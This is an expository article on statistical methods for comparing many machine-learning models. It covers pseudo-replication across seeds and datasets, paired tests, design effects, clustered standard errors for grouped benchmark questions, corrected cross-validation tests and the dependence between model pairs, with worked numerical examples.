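# Comparing many machine-learning models: pseudo-replication, mixed-effects models and multiple-comparison correction

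## What is being compared, and what a significance test assumes

Machine-learning researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers. ImageNet consists of labelled photographs, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A study that compares several models usually ends in a table with a row for each model and a column for each dataset, and most readers assume the model with the higher score is better. In *evalci*, which describes a software library for such comparisons, Chandrahas (2026) says the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model without checking whether chance could have produced the gap.

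A significance test checks whether a difference in scores is larger than chance would plausibly produce. It is easy to get wrong when a study has many models and repeated runs. The two main mistakes are counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence, and running dozens of tests but judging each as if it were the only one. Mixed-effects models address the first mistake. They are regressions that explicitly represent how the scores are grouped. Multiple-comparison corrections address the second by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Here "model" on its own always means a machine-learning system being compared, and the statistical tool is called a "mixed-effects model".

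### A benchmark study as an experiment

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, puts model comparison in the same class as drug trials and trials of crop varieties, where the experimenter varies one thing on purpose and other things vary anyway. In a benchmark study, these things form levels, with models at the top, then datasets, then the questions within each dataset. If the researchers train the models themselves, there is also the training seed, the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the same recipe with another seed gives a somewhat different model. A language model that samples its words can also answer the same question differently each time, which adds a level of repeated answers.

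Williams separates fixed factors, whose particular values interest the experimenter, from random factors, whose values are a sample from a larger population. Models are normally fixed, because the question is which of these six to use, while questions and seeds are normally random. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists the sources of random variation that a good test has to allow for: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels in the test set.

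The amount of noise differs a great deal between levels, and measuring it at one level does not establish how large it is at another. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, ran one model three times on the same questions. The standard deviation of the score was below half a point on all five tasks, so the scores are reproducible. But because the questions never changed, the reruns did not measure how much the score would vary on a different set of questions, which the paper treats as the larger source of uncertainty.

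Retraining can be much noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting, and they put the error from the choice of questions at only ±3.4 points. Three runs show that a drop like the one in the second run can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

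Repeated answers fall somewhere in between, depending on the settings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on a code-reasoning benchmark at two sampling temperatures (the setting for how freely a model departs from its most likely next word). Repeated answers contributed more noise than the choice of questions at 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Repeated runs in *ReasonBENCH* (2025) still varied at temperature zero.

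### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Suppose model A answers 200 of 400 questions correctly and scores 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes thinking of the 400 questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong answers with a proportion p correct out of n questions,

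standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 400 ) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 45.1% to 54.9%. The 95% describes the method: over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true value. It is not the probability that this particular interval does.

All of this holds even if a model always gives the same answer to a given question. Wang gives the example of two such models, one that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. The random draw of questions alone gives each model's count a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is almost no evidence that one model is better.

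Suppose model B answers 224 of the same 400 questions correctly, or 56%. Its standard error is also about 2.5 points. If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.5² + 2.5²), about 3.5 points. The 6-point gap would then be 1.70 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.09. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a position paper of the American Statistical Association, defines the p-value informally. In this example, it is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good and the other assumptions behind the calculation held. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

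The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally good. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found this and related misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. In benchmark work, the "other assumptions" matter more. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once. A tiny p-value may mean that the models differ, but it may equally mean that the data did not arise in the way the formula requires, or that someone selected the result because its p-value was tiny.

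Independence is the assumption that benchmark studies most often violate. The formula treats n as the number of independent observations, meaning that the result on one question doesn't help predict how far the next will deviate from the average. If a script mistakenly loads the question file four times, n rises from 400 to 1,600 and the standard error halves. The gap between A and B grows from 1.7 to 3.4 standard errors, and p drops from 0.09 to 0.0007, even though the repeated questions add no new information about either model.

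Real data hide the copies better. Williams reanalysed a test set of 20,343 one-second observations of mice on video, which came from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip. Consecutive seconds of one mouse in one clip are close to being the same observation, so Williams averaged within each combination and set n to 176. Those 176 are the independent units, the things whose number determines how much evidence there is for the claim. Miller makes the same point about language models: several answers to one question are not several independent draws, and pooling them all gives the wrong standard error. (When related questions come in groups, Miller uses a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation inside each group.)

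### The paired difference

A and B answered the same 400 questions, which the calculation above did not take into account. A paired difference is the difference between two models' scores on the same question, dataset or seed. On a single question it is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if they agree. Suppose both are right on 162 questions, only B on 62, only A on 38, and neither on 138. The average paired difference is (62 − 38)/400, the same 6 points as before. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 400 differences divided by √400, which is 2.5 points instead of 3.5. The gap is now 2.4 standard errors and p is 0.016, so the result is significant even though the scores and questions are unchanged.

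The gain comes from cancelling the difficulty of the questions. Williams writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the question + leftover noise.

Subtract B's score from A's on one question, and the overall average and the effect of the question drop out. What remains is the difference between the models plus leftover noise. In terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation),

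variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both models. If the two variances are equal, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the models' scores. Miller gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each variance is 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. Without pairing, the variance of the difference is 1/6 per question. The covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance to 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Miller reports a cut of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this is a mistake, because the formula in the same passage gives 1/12.

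A correlation near 0.5 is realistic. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the correlation in correctness on individual questions was between 0.40 and 0.52 for each pair of the four language models. Wang's rule of thumb, based on a very large collection of model pairs, implies a similar correlation: the paired variance is about the variance of one model alone, which is half the unpaired sum. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, halving the variance reduces the standard error of a difference from about 6 points to 4. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models also tended to give the same wrong answers, especially when both were accurate. Shared wrong answers are not quite the correlation in the formula, but they also suggest that models tend to fail on the same questions.

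Pairing does not always change the result of a significance test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the fifteen model pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, whether the test was paired or unpaired. But pairing requires no extra data when the models answer the same questions, so there is little reason to leave it out.

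### Three different claims

"A beats B" can mean at least three things, each with a different independent unit. Dietterich wrote the original taxonomy, and Williams reduces it to the three meanings most relevant here.

The narrowest claim is that one trained model is more accurate than another, either on the questions in this test set or on others like them. Which of the two a study means is a separate choice. The evidence for the claim comes from the models' results on the test questions. Dietterich gives the example of a company that builds one classifier into an instrument for sorting blood cells. The company cares only whether it has the better classifier, not how that classifier was produced.

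A claim about training methods is broader than a claim about particular trained models. Dietterich imagines an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail. The company ships the learning algorithm, and every customer ends up with a different filter, so the company needs to know how the algorithm performs on average over training sets and random starts. One run of each method is not enough to estimate that average, even with ten thousand test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that they had been ranking recipes on differences smaller than the variation between seeds. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each recipe.

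The broadest claim is that one method beats another on datasets of a certain kind, including untried ones. Dietterich called whether such a claim holds perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. The independent unit here is the dataset, so adding seeds or questions can't make up for having few datasets. Readers tend to take away this broad claim whether or not anyone tested it. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue in *The worst of both worlds* that machine-learning papers routinely imply that their results hold beyond the dataset and implementation they studied.

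### Six models, eight datasets, five seeds

The example from here on is an invented study in which a team compares six models, A to F, on eight datasets. A cell is one combination of model and dataset, and the team trains the model five times in each cell, using seeds 1 to 5. Each seed gives all six models the same random draw of training examples, so it makes sense to pair scores by seed. Every trained copy gets one score, its accuracy on that dataset's test questions, for a total of 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 scores.

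Six models form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. For any pair, say A and B, the team can subtract B's score from A's wherever the dataset and the seed match, which gives 8 × 5 = 40 paired differences. How much evidence those 40 differences provide depends on the claim.

| Claim about A and B | Independent unit | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| One trained copy of A beats one trained copy of B on a dataset | Question | Not visible: each score is already an average over questions |
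| A beats B on one dataset, on average over training runs | Seed | 5 |
| A beats B on datasets of this kind | Dataset | 8 |

There are two errors in the obvious analysis, which is to run a paired test on the 40 differences for each of the 15 pairs and report every p-value below 0.05.

One problem is that the test uses n = 40, when there are only eight independent units for concluding that A is better on datasets of this kind. If dataset 3 happens to suit A, it suits A under all five seeds, so the test counts the same chance advantage five times.

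The other problem is uncounted tests. Comparing six models in pairs takes fifteen tests. Even if all six were equally good and every p-value were sound, testing at the 0.05 level would produce 0.75 false positives on average. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, because a p-value selected from an unknown number of others is close to uninterpretable. Three of Mandujano Reyes's five significant pairs remained significant after a correction for all fifteen. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after a correction for all 36 pairs.

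Pseudo-replication and multiple comparisons need separate corrections. A stricter threshold for fifteen tests doesn't correct p-values that are too small because they were computed from 40 differences instead of eight, one per dataset. A team that averages over seeds and tests each pair of models on its eight dataset differences avoids that problem, but it still runs fifteen tests and needs to correct for them.

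## Pseudo-replication: counting repeated measurements as independent evidence

Ecologists have known for decades that it is an error to test 40 paired differences as if they came from 40 datasets. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines a researcher testing whether maple leaves rot faster one metre down in a lake than ten metres down. The researcher sinks eight net bags of leaves at one spot at each depth, waits a month, and compares how much each bag has lost. A t-test on the sixteen bags may well find a significant difference between the two spots. But two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and the experiment didn't measure that variation.

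Hurlbert calls this pseudo-replication and formally defines it as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the amount of noise against which the test judges the effect. Eight bags at one spot show how much bags vary within that spot, but testing a hypothesis about depth requires the variation between spots at the same depth. Hurlbert objects to combining this design with the t-test to support a claim about depth, not to either one on its own.

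Hurlbert reviewed 176 ecological field experiments published since 1960 and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used significance tests. Ronald Fisher, who founded modern experimental design, made the same mistake in 1923 when he tested for an effect of manure in a potato trial where all the manure was on one half of the field.

Hurlbert also distinguishes real replicates by the fact that collecting more of them never raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a weedkiller has no effect on beetles, and a researcher sprays one half of a field and leaves the other. The halves happen to hold 50 and 52 beetles per square metre. With 3 samples from each half, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 6% of the time. The rate is 9% with 10 samples and 16% with 30, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because enough samples will always detect the small difference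 that existed before spraying. If the researcher instead divides the field into many small plots and sprays a random selection, the rate is 5% for any number of plots.

Pseudo-replication usually can't be detected from the data alone. The course page *Independence & pseudoreplication* points out that skewed data or unequal variances show up in a diagnostic plot, but there is no such plot for independence. The analyst has to judge independence from how the experiment was run.

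Benchmark studies make this error in two ways. A team that trains on one dataset with many seeds and then claims that its method is better in general makes the same mistake as the leaf experiment. No analysis can support the claim, because the data don't show how the gap varies between datasets. The invented six-model study has eight datasets, so a valid test is possible, but a test on the 40 pooled differences mixes the variation between datasets with the variation between seeds. Hurlbert calls this "sacrificial" pseudo-replication, because the researcher collected the information that a valid test needs and then discarded it.

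Hurlbert's example of sacrificial pseudo-replication is an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, with two plots open to foxes and two fenced off. In one pair of plots 63% and 56% of the voles are male, and in the other pair 60% and 43%. Pooling all 303 voles gives a significant result, but 227 of them came from the plot with 43% males. A t-test on the four plots gives a p-value of about 0.5. Pooling the questions of several benchmarks has the same flaw when one benchmark is much larger than the rest.

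### What five seeds are evidence for

To put numbers on the five seeds of the six-model study, take Williams's sum for a score, with datasets in place of questions, and add an interaction:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the dataset + interaction + seed noise.

The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does on a particular dataset than the model's general level and the dataset's difficulty would predict. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points between datasets, 2 points for the interaction and 1 point for seed noise. In a paired difference between A and B, the effect of the dataset cancels, as does anything a seed does equally to both models. The average gap remains, plus two interactions and two lots of seed noise:

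variance of one paired difference = 2 × 2² + 2 × 1² = 8 + 2 = 10.

The 8 is the variance between datasets in how large the gap is. The 2 is the variance between seeds on one dataset.

If the claim is that A beats B on dataset 3, averaged over training runs, the five seeds are proper replicates. The average gap across them has a standard error of √(2/5) = 0.63 points. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 1.8 points either way. But the gap on another dataset typically differs from the average gap across datasets by √8 = 2.8 points, and fifty more seeds on dataset 3 would not reduce that uncertainty.

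*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to computing experiments in general. A network simulation may record a million packets, but if they all come from one run with one seed, there is one independent result. The guide recommends reducing each run to a single number, such as its average delay, and computing all statistics from those numbers, with ten seeds as a practical minimum. It treats the seed as the usual unit in a simulation study, which suits a claim about one simulated setup. In the six-model study, the seeds are nested within datasets, so following the advice literally would still give 40 differences.

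Seeds can also be nested. One public collection has 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. Fine-tuning each copy with five further seeds would give 125 models, but the five that share a pretraining run would resemble each other. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses the collection to study how scores vary between runs, and keeps one fine-tuning seed per copy so that its 25 runs are independent. Averaging the scores of five fine-tuned models from each copy would also have given 25 independent numbers, with slightly less noise, but they would have described averages instead of single runs.

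### The design effect

How much does the pooled test overstate its evidence? Take G groups with m measurements in each, so n = G × m in total. In the example a group is a dataset and a measurement is one paired difference, so G = 8, m = 5 and n = 40. Call the variance between groups V₁ and the variance within a group V₂. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

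ρ = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

It is also the correlation between two measurements from the same group, since V₁ is exactly what they have in common.

The average of one group has variance V₁ + V₂/m. Averaging the m measurements shrinks the within-group part and leaves the between-group part alone. The average of G independent groups therefore has variance

(V₁ + V₂/m) / G.

Writing V for the total V₁ + V₂, and substituting V₁ = ρV and V₂ = (1 − ρ)V, gives

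(V / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance that the ordinary formula gives for n independent measurements. The second is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and grouping doesn't change the variance. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m, and every later measurement in a group duplicates the first. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative.

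In the example, ρ = 8/10 = 0.8, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 and the effective sample size is 40/4.2, or about 9.5. Treating all 40 differences as independent gives a standard error of √(10/40) = 0.50 points. The correct standard error is √(8/8 + 2/40) = 1.02 points, about twice as large.

The effective sample size is a little above eight because five seeds average out some of the seed noise. Adding more seeds can't raise it above G/ρ, which is 10 here.

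The standard error of 0.50, which is too small for a claim about datasets of this kind, is too large for a claim about which model is better on exactly these eight. For that narrower claim, variation in the gap between datasets is part of the result and not a source of error. Only seed noise counts, so the standard error is √(2/40) = 0.22.

The correlation depends on what the team is averaging. For the raw scores of a single model, the between-dataset variance is 10² + 2² = 104 out of a total of 105, so ρ is 0.99 and the design effect is 4.96. The standard error of the model's average score is 3.6 points. Pairing removes most of the between-dataset variance but not the interaction, so a paired test can still be pseudo-replicated.

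### What happens to the test

With a standard error of 0.50, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 × 0.50 = 0.98 points in either direction. If A and B are equally good on average, the observed gap still varies from study to study with a standard deviation of 1.02, so the nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 34% of the time.

Adding seeds to the same eight datasets makes this worse:

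| Seeds per dataset | Paired differences | Standard error if treated as independent | Correct standard error | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 5% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 34% |
| 20 | 160 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 63% |
| 100 | 800 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 83% |

(The first row assumes a t-test with the correct multiplier for eight values. The others use 1.96.) The problem is the same as in Hurlbert's beetle field. The correct standard error hardly changes after the first few seeds, while the one the test uses keeps falling. Adding datasets is a better use of computing time. Sixteen datasets with one seed each give a standard error of 0.79 from 16 training runs per model, whereas the study's 40 runs per model give 1.02.

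The six-model study has fifteen pairs, so if all six models were equally good, the pooled test would produce about five false positives on average, compared with 0.75 for a sound test. These averages hold even though the fifteen tests are not independent, since many pairs share a model. Even with the threshold divided by fifteen, each pair would still have a 15% chance of a false positive, against the intended 0.33%.

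### Averaging within each dataset

The simplest fix is to average before testing. For each dataset, the team averages the five differences between A and B, then runs a paired t-test on the eight averages. Each average has variance 8 + 2/5 = 8.4, so the standard error is √(8.4/8) = 1.02, which is the correct value. The team doesn't need to know ρ or the design effect.

Suppose the eight averages of A minus B are 5.1, −1.8, 3.9, 0.4, 4.6, −2.5, 2.2 and 1.7 points. A is ahead on six of the eight datasets and by 1.7 points on average. The standard deviation of the eight averages is 2.84, so the standard error is 2.84/√8 = 1.01 and the t-statistic is 1.69. With seven degrees of freedom, p is 0.13. Suppose also that the individual seeds scatter around these averages with the variance of 2 assumed above. The pooled test on all 40 differences has the same average gap but a standard error of 0.47,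 which gives a t-statistic of 3.60 and a p-value of 0.0009. This result would remain significant even after multiplying the p-value by fifteen to allow for all the pairs.

A test that treats datasets as the independent units needs a larger gap because its standard error is about twice as large and the multiplier for seven degrees of freedom is 2.36. At the assumed standard deviations, A has to lead by about 2.4 points for the difference to be significant with eight datasets.

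Eight datasets give a poor estimate of the variance between datasets. If the eight averages have a standard deviation of 2.9, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1.9 to 5.9. The t-test on the averages accounts for this uncertainty by using a larger multiplier than 1.96. Estimating the design effect from the 40 differences and inflating the standard error by hand does not account for it if the multiplier stays at 1.96.

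*Independence & pseudoreplication* mentions two drawbacks of averaging. It discards information about how much the repeated measurements vary, and it makes no sense when they differ in kind, such as scores from successive stages of training. Mixed-effects models keep the individual measurements and can handle both problems. Hurlbert argued that nested analyses of variance, a more elaborate alternative at the time, have no more power to detect an effect than a test on the averages and offer more chances for mistakes. That holds for a balanced table like this one, with five seeds in every cell.

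### Ninety pairs and nine cells

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, ran both analyses on the same real data. The study compared a small and a larger penalty for wrong answers in the validation score that decides which saved version of a classifier to keep after training. The aim was to see which penalty selected better classifiers, measured by macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure that gives every class equal weight.

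The experiment covered MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each under four training conditions, such as less data or deliberately wrong labels. Ahmadian later added a third dataset, EMNIST, under one condition. This makes nine cells, where a cell is one dataset under one training condition. Each cell had five seeds, and Ahmadian selected a classifier from each training run in two ways, by keeping the best version from the whole run and by stopping early. The experiment therefore produced 9 × 5 × 2 = 90 paired differences for each of two versions of the validation score, Brier and logarithmic.

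The plan, fixed before the results came in, was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on all 90 pairs. This paired test uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. It gave p = 0.017 for both versions, and 0.034 after Holm's correction for running two tests. Ahmadian then recognised that the two selections from one training run are repeated measurements of that run, and that all ten differences in a cell share a dataset and training condition. When the differences were averaged within each of the nine cells, the same test gave p = 0.625 for the Brier version and 0.219 for the logarithmic one. Ahmadian's main analysis, which uses only the eight cells of the original design, gave 0.50 and 0.125 respectively.

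The size of the effect hardly changed, but its standard error roughly doubled. For the Brier version, the larger penalty was ahead by 0.31 points over the 90 pairs and by 0.36 over the eight cells. Dividing the reported standard deviations by the square root of the sample size gives standard errors of 0.12 points for the pairs and 0.24 for the cells, so the pooled analysis overstated its precision by about the same factor as in the invented study.

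The null result is weak evidence, however, because in many cells both penalties selected the same classifiers. The difference in those cells was zero, and the Wilcoxon test drops zeros. Only three of the eight cells had a non-zero difference for the Brier version, and only five for the logarithmic one. With three differences, there are 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of signs under the null hypothesis, and the two most extreme give the smallest possible p-value, 2/8 = 0.25. With five differences, the smallest is 2/32 = 0.06. The cell-level test therefore could not have been significant for either version. Ahmadian says that the design had no power analysis and that failing to reject is not evidence of no effect.

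The choice of independent unit is also debatable. Ahmadian warns that the eight cells are not independent samples of classification problems, because four come from MNIST and four from CIFAR-10, and anything peculiar to MNIST affects all four of its cells. For a claim about new datasets, the original design has two independent units, which is too few for any useful test. Ahmadian reads the study as a case study on two datasets, which seems right. The pooled p-value of 0.017 was not evidence for a general effect, and the study leaves open whether there is one.

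### Questions that come in groups

The same problem arises inside a single benchmark when its questions come in groups. A reading-comprehension test asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to miss several of them. Miller handles this with a clustered standard error, which estimates the shared variation from the scores themselves. For n questions,

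clustered variance = ordinary variance of the average + (1/n²) × the sum of (score of question i − average) × (score of question j − average),

where the sum includes every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. The clustered standard error is the square root. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage at once, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If the questions in a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula returns.

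Miller's formula generalizes the design effect by dropping the assumption that every group has the same size and internal correlation. Mandujano Reyes shows that if every pair of questions in a group has the same covariance, the sum in the formula is on average that covariance times the number of pairs, which is what the design effect counts. When questions are much more redundant in some passages than in others, Miller's formula still works, while a calculation with one common correlation is an approximation.

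Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from Miller's ratios. The design effect is the ratio squared, and the effective number of questions is the total divided by the design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect | Effective questions |
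|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a smaller effective sample size, because it has about 16 questions per passage, against three or four in RACE-H, and questions on the same passage seem to be more strongly related. In MGSM, where every group has ten questions, the design effect of 3.5 implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, so a model's success on a problem in one language moderately predicts its success on the same problem in another.

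In simulations with 250 groups, Mandujano Reyes found ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1, increasing with group size and correlation strength. Miller's ratios are in the same range, except the one for DROP.

These ratios apply to the average score of one model and don't carry over directly to a comparison of two. Taking paired differences cancels much of the effect of a passage's difficulty, but not the tendency of one model to beat the other on particular passages. An analyst comparing two models should use the version of the formula that Miller gives for paired differences instead of multiplying the standard error of the gap by 3.05.

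The clustered formula also needs many groups. When the groups are of equal size, its paired version is almost identical to a t-test on the group averages, except that it divides by the number of groups instead of one fewer, and analysts normally use it with a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the t-test's larger one. These differences don't matter with 588 passages, but with the eight datasets of the six-model study they would raise the false-positive rate to about 11%. That is far better than 34%, but the t-test on eight averages achieves 5% with less work.

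### Cross-validation folds

Researchers with a single, modest dataset often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the data into ten equal parts, or folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. Comparing two methods this way gives ten paired differences. These differences are not independent, so they violate an assumption of the paired t-test, which is a natural choice for paired data. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is part of the training data in the other nine rounds.

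Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed papers in high-impact journals that used cross-validation to compare predictive performance. Of the 210 papers whose tests on fold-level results they could assess, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. The rate was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or in papers that shared their data and code. It covers only papers that stated their method clearly, and more than half of the papers that compared models did not clearly report any test or confidence interval.

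To measure the false-positive rate, they made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the labels of the same share of examples independently in each copy, and ran the same algorithm on both. Neither copy is better on average, so a sound test should reject 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test rejected about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers often repeat cross-validation with new random folds to get a more stable estimate. After 30 repetitions, with 300 differences in the test, the rate was 77%, and it kept rising towards 100% with more repetitions. As with the added seeds in the six-model study, every repetition reuses the same data, so it adds differences to the test but almost no new evidence.

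The design effect explains why this is harder to correct than the seed problem. Suppose the K fold-level differences each have variance V and any two have correlation ρ. Their average has variance (V/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ), as before. Their sample variance also underestimates V, averaging V(1 − ρ), because whatever the folds share does not make them vary. In the six-model study, the shared part shows up in the averages of the eight datasets, which vary by more than seed noise can explain. A single round of cross-validation is only one group, so its average and sample variance are not enough to estimate V and ρ separately.

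Any correction therefore has to assume something about ρ. The best-known one comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, a conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2003. They considered repeated random splits of a dataset into a training part and a test part, and assumed that a model's error on an example depends on the example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in it. The correlation between two splits then comes only from the test examples they happen to share, and it equals the test set's share of the data. The variance of the average over K splits becomes

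sample variance × (1/K + size of test set / size of training set),

where the ordinary t-test has only the 1/K. For ten-fold cross-validation the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.45. The correction takes one extra term and no extra computing. However many times the researcher repeats the procedure, the second term remains, so the standard error can't shrink to nothing.

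Nadeau and Bengio tested the corrected test on samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset, comparing a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the two were equally good, the uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected the null hypothesis far more often than the nominal 10%, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. The corrected test was also better at detecting real differences than Dietterich's test, which runs two-fold cross-validation five times.

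The formula's assumption is only roughly true, because learning algorithms do depend on which examples they see. The folds of one cross-validation round also share no test examples, so the formula, which was derived for a different setting, is only an approximation there. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. The test held its 5% level under a different way of simulating equal models. It is a large improvement on the ordinary t-test, but whether it keeps false positives to 5% depends on the data.

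Zeng and colleagues propose a design that lets researchers measure the correlation. Their SHARP test splits the dataset at random into two halves, runs cross-validation separately inside each, and repeats this with many random splits. The two halves of a split share no examples, so their results are independent, and the spread between them shows the true variance. Nadeau and Bengio had used the same idea in a second, more conservative method. SHARP kept false positives close to 5% in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. However, every model trains on less than half of the data, so the test compares the methods at a smaller training size than the researcher probably cares about.

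Researchers with several separate datasets don't need to estimate ρ if their claim is about datasets of that kind. They can run cross-validation on each dataset, average the paired differences over all folds and repetitions, and run the test on these averages, one per dataset. The folds inside a dataset may be correlated to any degree, because the correlation affects only the noise in each dataset's average, which the spread of the averages already includes. The same applies to the five seeds in the six-model study if their training sets overlap.

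## Why pairs that share a model are not independent

Some studies treat each pair of models as a data point, for example to ask whether models from the same company make the same mistakes. This can also overcount the evidence. Thirty-eight models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so the pairs are not independent. The amount of evidence depends mostly on the number of models.

### Fifteen gaps from six scores

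The simplest pair data are signed differences, such as A's average score minus B's. The six-model study has fifteen of them, but five are enough to determine the rest. If A is 1.7 points ahead of B and B is 0.8 ahead of C, then A is 2.5 ahead of C. The five gaps between F and the other models, for example, give the other ten by subtraction.

If A's score is too high by chance, A looks too good in all five comparisons that involve it. Suppose the noise in the six scores is independent, with variance σ² for each. The gaps A − B and A − C then each have variance 2σ², and both contain the σ² from A, so the correlation between them is 0.5. The gaps A − B and C − D have no model in common and are uncorrelated. (These correlations also affect how strict a correction for fifteen tests has to be.)

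Suppose the team wants to know whether larger models score higher, and regresses the fifteen score gaps on the fifteen gaps in the logarithm of model size. The slope is exactly the same as in a regression on the six models. But the regression on gaps estimates its noise as if it had 14 degrees of freedom, while six models and a fitted line leave only four. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(14/4) = 1.87. Running the regression on the six scores avoids this error.

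### Measurements that belong to a pair

Other pair data do not reduce to one number per model. Such data include how similar two models' answers are, how often they make the same mistake, and how well a jailbreak developed on one works on the other, averaged over both directions. But each model still affects all of its pairs. For instance, a model with an unusual writing style will give answers unlike those of every other model in the study.

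Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write the value for models i and j as

x_ij = μ + g_i + g_j + e_ij,

where μ is the overall average, g_i and g_j are the effects of the two models, and e_ij is specific to the pair. Call the variance of the model effects σ_g² and the variance of the pair-specific part σ_e², and assume that all of these terms are independent. Two pairs that share a model then have covariance σ_g², and two pairs with no model in common have covariance zero. Economists use the same structure for links between people. In *Network Data* (2019), the link between persons 1 and 2 may covary with the link between 1 and 3, because both depend on person 1, while the link between 3 and 4 is independent of the link between 1 and 2.

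To get the variance of the average over all pairs of M models, note that each model is in M − 1 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Its effect therefore enters the average with weight 2/M, and the average equals

μ + (2/M) × (sum of the M model effects) + (average of the pair-specific parts).

The sum of the model effects has variance Mσ_g². Multiplying by (2/M)² gives the first term of the result:

variance of the average = 4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/(number of pairs).

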